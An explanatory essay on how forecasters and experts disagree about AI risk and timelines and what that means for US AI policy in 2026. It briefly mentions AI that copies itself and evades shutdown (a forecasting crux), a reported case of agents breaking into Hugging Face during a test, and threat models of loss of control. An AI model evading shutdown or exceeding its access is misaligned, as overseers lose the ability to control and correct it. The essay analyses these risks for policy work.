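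The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. A sceptic who was wrong about the Olympiad may still be right that AI won't kill everyone, since the Olympiad result is little evidence of what a capable AI would do or how people would respond. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

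### The 250-fold disagreement

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had not engaged deeply enough with the other side, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

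Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The institute chose people it expected to disagree, so this 250-fold gap does not show how far apart experts usually are.

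Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them.

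In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he had no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. The result is not unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

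### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030, and forecast the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would then think about the chance of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much a person could expect to learn from it. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event, the score is:

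value of information = H(P(*U*)) − [P(*C*) × H(P(*U* if *C*)) + P(not *C*) × H(P(*U* if not *C*))]

Here H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The formula gives a person's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning whether the event happened.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Finding out would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, yet this would have been one of the better cruxes for the concerned group. A crux's score depends on how likely the event is as well as how much it would change the estimate, so an event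 that would sharply raise someone's estimate scores low if they are almost sure it won't happen.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median pair of opponents should expect the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

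These are the groups' median answers for five of the events, with the concerned group's figure first.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
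| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% |

The METR finding would narrow the gap much more as a ratio than as a difference. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, which would cut the ratio between the groups from 250 to 25, but the difference would still be 24 percentage points.

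Among possible events by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind by people it already trusted. The concerned group's estimate would drop to 6% if well-known AI safety researchers became much less worried, but the sceptics' estimate would not change. People might simply be deferring to those they trust, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that when someone whose reasoning they trust changes their mind, they would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence. Faster economic growth, which commentators often treat as an important sign, made no difference to the median person's estimate in either group.

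Low scores were partly unavoidable, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever rising to 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, so they could not tell how people would react to several surprises together. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions.

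### What the groups disagreed about in the long run

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

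Together, the sceptics' two answers imply that people could stay in charge for centuries after AI surpasses them at most mental work. That is close to the normal technology view, although the sceptics' reasons were partly different. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. However, the groups still disagreed widely about the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity by 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%, so the difficulty of killing everyone can't be the main reason for their disagreement.

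The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing. Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics mainly expect things to go wrong later. That may be right, but the question also added outcomes much milder than extinction, as well as extending the deadline by about 900 years, and the published medians do not show how much each change narrowed the gap.

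Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that their position required such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

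### Movement since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey provides better evidence of change because it can repeat a question with the same people. Panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale in the first wave (summer 2025) and the eighth (April and May 2026). The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also tracked the public.

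| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025 superforecasters most often chose level 7, a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, as the most likely outcome. By 2026 their most common choice was level 8, which includes electricity. Their average moved about twice as far as the experts' average, so the gap between the two fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. But the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

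About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their old answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. The averages of two groups can also converge while the people within each group disagree with each other as much as before.

The largest published revisions came in autumn 2026, from people who follow AI closely. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, even the team member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole team now thinks it is likely to arrive in 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

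Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

These revisions are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the forecasters were watching the same few companies during the same few months. People who change their views dramatically are also more likely to publish the fact than people who see the same results and keep their views.

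### The mathematics results, read two ways

Patel's main reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

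Other results followed, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI in November. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of class groups in number theory. A team of AI agents produced the proof with a mathematician's guidance. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

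People who expect an intelligence explosion see this as a preview of what AI will do in AI research. AI's successes in mathematics went from occasional to numerous within months, and AI research also has many problems with measurable answers, such as whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. If AI can find ideas that mathematicians missed for decades, they argue, it should be able to find better ways to train AI.

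The other reading relies on the large difference that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks. A proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians had already decided which problems were worth solving. On this reading, the results show how far AI has advanced on checkable tasks but provide little evidence about whether it can run a research programme.

Some details of the mathematics count against a narrow version of the second reading, in which AI mostly searches for counterexamples, single cases that prove a conjecture false. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reported the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's opinion that AI invented a completely new construction to prove the Unique Games Conjecture,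 a central problem in her field.

The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with a proof that a computer could check. The lack of such proofs in the other papers does not show that the gulf is closing, because the model could still have learned its skills on problems that computers can mark.

AI research includes both work that a computer can check and work that is more open-ended. A computer can measure whether a change to a training method works, but the test may take weeks and many chips, whereas checking a formal proof is usually quick and takes little computing power. Choosing which experiments to run on those chips is closer to open-ended work. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence that AI can supply new technical ideas for AI research, but weaker evidence that AI research as a whole will speed up as much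 as mathematics did.

Further results could show which reading is right. If Patel is right, independent measurements should show AI research speeding up sharply during 2027, and expert reviewers should begin to accept AI agents' papers on open-ended research questions. If the gulf is real and lasting, AI will keep solving famous problems while reviewers keep rejecting those papers.

The adversarial collaboration had already asked participants how a mathematical breakthrough might change their opinions about catastrophe. In 2023, the median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, compared with 10% in the concerned group. Neither group expected such a breakthrough to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't, while the concerned group's estimate was slightly lower if it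 happened. The autumn's results went far beyond what most people imagined in 2023, so participants might react more strongly now. But their answers suggest that news about AI's capabilities can change when people expect advanced AI without changing how dangerous they think it will be.

### Converging, or moving the same way?

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI, under some definitions, fell from 50 years to five. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods as a stronger signal than any one forecast.

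A shared move towards earlier dates can look like convergence even if neither side has accepted any of the other's reasoning. Suppose one analyst expects AGI in four years and another expects it in 24. If new results lead both to halve their estimates, the gap falls from 20 years to ten, but the second analyst still expects to wait six times as long as the first. If both instead cut two years from their estimates, the gap stays at 20 years and the second expects to wait 11 times as long as the first.

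The autumn revisions don't show which of these is happening between the two main views. The AI Futures Project already had one of the earliest forecasts and moved it earlier still, which would widen the gap if no one else had changed theirs. But Patel and Sentinel moved their forecasts towards the project's. LEAP's experts gave their forecasts, with a median of 2050, in the spring, about five months before OpenAI released its proofs, so comparing that date with November's forecasts mixes a difference of opinion with a difference in what people knew.

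Estimates of the danger show no sign of a matching rise. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave about 5% for a very similar question. LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure does not mean that AI specialists have become less worried. Someone would have to ask the tournament's participants again to find out whether they have.

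## When does the disagreement block government planning?

Governments have to make decisions about AI while forecasts of its danger remain far apart. They can still plan, because many measures are worth taking whichever view is right. The disagreement makes planning harder when people who hold one view recommend a measure that those who hold the other consider harmful. Even then, a worried official and a sceptical one may make the same choice.

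### Policies that divide the two views

The deepest conflict is over who should have powerful models. If superintelligence is close, a government has good reason to keep the number of developers small, because it can watch a few companies but not everyone who has downloaded a model. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "nonproliferation" and argue that it makes society less safe if AI is a normal technology. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to study the best models. If a restricted model leaked, a government that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

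Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spread AI widely so that defenders can use it. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. They prefer to counter AI-written phishing emails with better spam filters and browser warnings, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. They admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, so defenders may have to wait for their advantage.

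A state crash programme to build AGI is just as divisive. A US congressional commission has recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sets out what the United States would need to do if "sprinters", who think AGI is imminent, are right. It would build data centres as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips, try to hold back China's AGI projects and give up other long-term defence investments, perhaps including its next fighter aircraft and attack submarine. Those sacrifices make sense if the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead permanently. But if AGI doesn't arrive, the United States will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China cements its industrial dominance. Webster's "skeptics" would buy ships and long-range weapons instead.

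Some people who take AGI seriously also doubt that a crash programme would work. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed AGI at the US Capitol. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), panelists pointed out that the Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance. Private companies do most AI development, and much of it is open and international. People who fear losing control of AI have another reason to object, because a race leaves less time for safety work. And if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, an open bid for AGI would invite sabotage.

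Requiring government approval before a company releases a model would let officials catch dangerous abilities before criminals can use them. Sarma and colleagues describe the harm that poorly designed rules of this kind could do if the danger is distant. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than startups, open models become harder to release, and people drop research they would otherwise have done. Officials can't count inventions that never happened, so they may underestimate this harm. Approval before release also addresses only part of the danger that the superintelligence view describes. In *AI 2027*, the danger grows inside the company, which uses its best models for research long before selling them.

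Sprinters want strict embargoes on advanced chips because they expect the first country to reach AGI to keep its advantage. Webster's sceptics think the controls could backfire, partly because they hope China will waste money on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building a capable model, so a government would have to keep tightening its restrictions for them to work. Someone could accept the normal technology view and still favour chip controls. If power comes from using AI widely, as Ding argues, China needs many chips to run models across its economy. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" strategy aims for this kind of widespread use, and a chip shortage would slow it down.

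### How likely does superintelligence have to be?

A simple rule shows when a difference in forecasts should change a decision. Suppose a measure brings a benefit *B* if superintelligence is near and does harm *H* if it is not, and let *p* be the probability that it is near. The expected benefit is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The benefit is larger, and the measure worth adopting, when:

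*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

In their November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The table applies the rule to estimates of 20% and 50%, using made-up values for three measures.

| Measure | *B* | *H* | Threshold | Expected net benefit at 20% | Expected net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 95 | 5 | 5% | +15 | +45 |
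| Costly restriction | 70 | 30 | 30% | −10 | +20 |
| The same restriction, made easier to reverse | 70 | 10 | 12.5% | +6 | +30 |

Both people should adopt the cheap precaution, although one thinks superintelligence is two and a half times as likely as the other does. They disagree about the costly restriction because its 30% threshold lies between their estimates. Both would reject a measure with a 60% threshold. Differing estimates therefore block agreement only on measures whose thresholds lie between them.

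Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so officials don't need to assign a value to either, but they do need to judge whether the harm is closer to a twentieth of the benefit or half of it. Better design can also end a deadlock. For example, an expiry date might reduce the harm of a restriction from 30 to 10 if superintelligence turns out to be distant, and both people would then support it. A firmer sceptic, who gives superintelligence a 1% chance, would still refuse all three measures in the table, and would support a measure only if its harm were less than about a hundredth of its benefit.

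People also disagree about *B* and *H*. Suppose two officials both put the chance of superintelligence at 30%. One thinks a licensing law has a benefit of 90 and a harm of 10, which gives a threshold of 10%. The other thinks the benefit and the harm are both 30, which gives a threshold of 50%. The first will vote for the law and the second against it, and better forecasts of AI progress won't settle their disagreement about its benefit and harm. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who can accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

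Sometimes experts disagree about whether *B* is positive at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation could help create the superintelligence it is meant to prevent, because it encourages developers to give their AI systems more autonomy and more access to data so that the systems can make safety decisions. If they are right, the policy does harm on both views and no probability would justify it. People who fear an AI takeover can make the same argument against a crash programme. Experts could therefore agree about when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about whether to adopt either policy.

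The common argument for preparing early is that *H* is small. If a government prepares in the 2020s and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, it will still have gained technical staff, testing laboratories and a way to monitor progress. This argument supports building testing laboratories, but it doesn't support cancelling a submarine. Sarma and colleagues accept it for many measures but warn that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

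### American policy in autumn 2026

Disagreement among experts seems to have kept the US government from planning between September and December 2026. Officials alternated between dismissing the danger and acting on it, an inconsistency that began before the autumn. In June, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing leading models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and opened it to everyone after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government was in practice approving releases. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the government's standards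 were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check the monitoring again, and have a board committee oversee all three. The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally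 binding and said companies should police themselves.

On 4 October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strong American laws as well as international ones.

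Two weeks later the administration set deadlines for the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

Expert disagreement explains little of the contrast between the "hoax" claim and the accord. The claim differs from the normal technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause serious harm and want governments to prepare for it. Trump himself expected AI to be enormously powerful. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that data centres were the "oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). But he denied that AI could escape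 human control, and he gave no forecast or technical argument for holding both views.

Other motives fit his statements better. In the same call, he said critics of AI were helping people who didn't want it to succeed, who could be political opponents or China. Basu also points to the booming stock market, the visible construction of data centres and power stations, and technology executives who compete for the president's attention. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine for the stock market.

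Agreement among experts would not necessarily have produced a consistent AI policy in the White House. Basu notes that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but that didn't change his position. A consensus about AI might have had more influence on Congress or the public.

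Chip exports show the influence of lobbying and scandal even more clearly. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 16 November, during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Experts disagree about whether chip controls work, but the timing suggests that lobbying helped loosen them and the scandal helped tighten them.

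Party politics shaped the debate in Congress, where Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Much of that concern was about local electricity and water use, which is unrelated to when superintelligence might arrive.

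By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release.

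Some arguments over these bills concern how American government works. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a drafting problem. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the act might not have applied to that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model.

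Lawmakers can also avoid the dispute over superintelligence by regulating defined harms. The July text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Applying that definition doesn't require agreement on what AGI means. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also nearly agreed on the chance of a similar event.

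The forecasting dispute most clearly affects proposals to limit AI progress itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. That power could be extremely valuable if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, but someone who expects gradual progress would see mostly drawbacks. Another bill, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, goes much further and would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026).

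The SAFE AI Act may take effect too slowly for its strongest supporters. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, so the limits on automated research could start after the development they are meant to address.

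Rivalry with China, lobbying and party politics explain more of the autumn's reversals than expert disagreement does. The disagreement mattered most for limits on AI progress. It did not stop a president who had called the danger a hoax from asking companies to hire safety auditors, a measure with a low cost and therefore a low threshold. The remaining dispute is over whether audits and standards should be compulsory. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for independent audits and safety standards that the government would set and enforce. Compulsory audits would probably do more good than voluntary ones, because a company couldn't drop them when they became inconvenient, but they would also cost more.

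### Planning for predictions to fail

Security planners had to deal with unreliable forecasts long before AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that long-range predictions about national security fail so regularly that planners should expect to be wrong. He wanted the armed forces to shorten the time between deciding on equipment and using it, and to favour equipment they could adapt to unforeseen wars. On this argument, a defence ministry can plan without deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2050, but it should be wary of buying anything that is useful only if one of those dates is right.

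Danzig's advice is harder to follow for choices that can't be delayed or undone. A ministry can update software every month, but developing a submarine requires committing to the whole project at the start. If the shortest AI timelines are right, the ministry may also have no time to adapt.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, therefore put more weight on preparing for the most difficult outcomes. They point out that events often overturn presidents' priorities. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers in such cases could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for how bad they might get. They want officials to prepare for an AI crisis this decade, whether or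 not those officials expect AI to live up to its promise.

Sarma and colleagues describe the same practice in defence planning. Planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely it is. They choose situations that are plausible, serious and difficult to prepare for. Writing a plan and running an exercise cost little, so the threshold for doing either is very low.

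A government that studies its options for a rival's sudden breakthrough loses little if the breakthrough never comes, but one that acts as if the breakthrough is already happening might start a war over a mistake. Officials also have to decide which outcome is worst. For some it is an AI that nobody controls, and for others it is a government or company that uses AI to gain permanent power. Putting all advanced AI under one authority might protect against the loss of control but would make a seizure of power easier. "Assume the worst" is good advice about what to study, but it doesn't help a government choose which danger to accept when it can't reduce both.

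### Should probabilities of extinction guide policy?

The threshold rule is hard to apply when the possible loss is enormous, because the decision then depends on telling very small probabilities apart. Suppose a restriction could prevent human extinction, and a government values preventing extinction 10,000 times as much as avoiding the harm the restriction would do. The threshold falls to about 0.01%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% would support the restriction and someone who puts it at 0.0001% would oppose it.

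In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, which leaves forecasters with only their personal judgement.

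A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, so they report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Forecasting contests use scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities, but the two forecasters' scores would be nearly identical. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score higher.

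Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open models has to explain the ban to the companies and researchers it harms, and a forecaster's 10% risk estimate is not an adequate explanation. They also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero could justify almost any policy.

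Small probabilities of extinction can't support large restrictions by themselves. But a government that ignores these probabilities still makes a judgement about the risk. If it refuses a precaution that is justified only when the probability is at least 5%, it is acting as though the probability were below 5%. Leaving that judgement unstated makes it harder to challenge.

One of the essay's readers objected that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about probability that they can't support with past cases or a precise model. In reply to a related point, they say the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable, but governments don't apply it everywhere. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling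 it, even if regulators have no proof that it is dangerous. Better forecasts won't settle which rule should apply to AI, because that is a question about values.

The argument is also much weaker against other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. Forecasting whether AI will soon automate AI research is closer to forecasting a milestone than an extinction risk, if the question is well defined. Many precautions don't depend on an extinction estimate, because the losses from ordinary cyberattacks already justify them.

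Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast of catastrophe from AI can mislead a government, because it may already reflect the laws and safety work that the forecaster expects. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and were certain that governments would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission because the risk was low. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much that policy would change the risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters give separate estimates for different policies.

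## Can pooled forecasts give governments a usable estimate?

Pooled forecasts can give governments good estimates of how likely an event is in the next few months, such as two countries going to war this year. They are much less useful for estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, because reasonable ways of combining the same forecasts give very different answers, and nobody can find out in time which one was best.

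### Why averaging works

Much of the error in a forecast is random. Suppose 25 people each miss the right probability by about ten percentage points, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically miss by only about two points, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if all 25 are ten points too high because they read the same misleading report, their average will also be ten points too high. Averaging works only if people's mistakes are at least partly independent and everyone is answering the same question.

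People also disagree because they know different things. Psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research that identified superforecasters, explains with Karvetski and other colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a simple average is enough when forecasters have roughly the same information and make random mistakes in turning it into numbers. When each forecaster holds a different piece of the evidence, averaging produces an underconfident forecast. If two detectives follow separate leads and each becomes 70% sure that the same suspect is guilty, someone who had seen both leads would be more than 70% sure.

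Organisers of forecasting tournaments can deal with both problems when the questions are short-term. Within months, they can see which forecasters are accurate, give those people's forecasts more weight and adjust the pooling formula to fit the results.

### The pooling formulas

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

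The median is the middle probability when everyone's probabilities are put in order, or the mean of the middle two if the number of people is even. One extreme answer can move the mean a long way but hardly affects the median of a large group.

To find the geometric mean of odds, first turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 25% becomes 1/3. Then multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root:

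pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back to a probability. Because this method works in ratios, a change from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a change from 1% to 9%, whereas the first change barely affects the arithmetic mean.

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% to correct for the timidity of averages. The usual way is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

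extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

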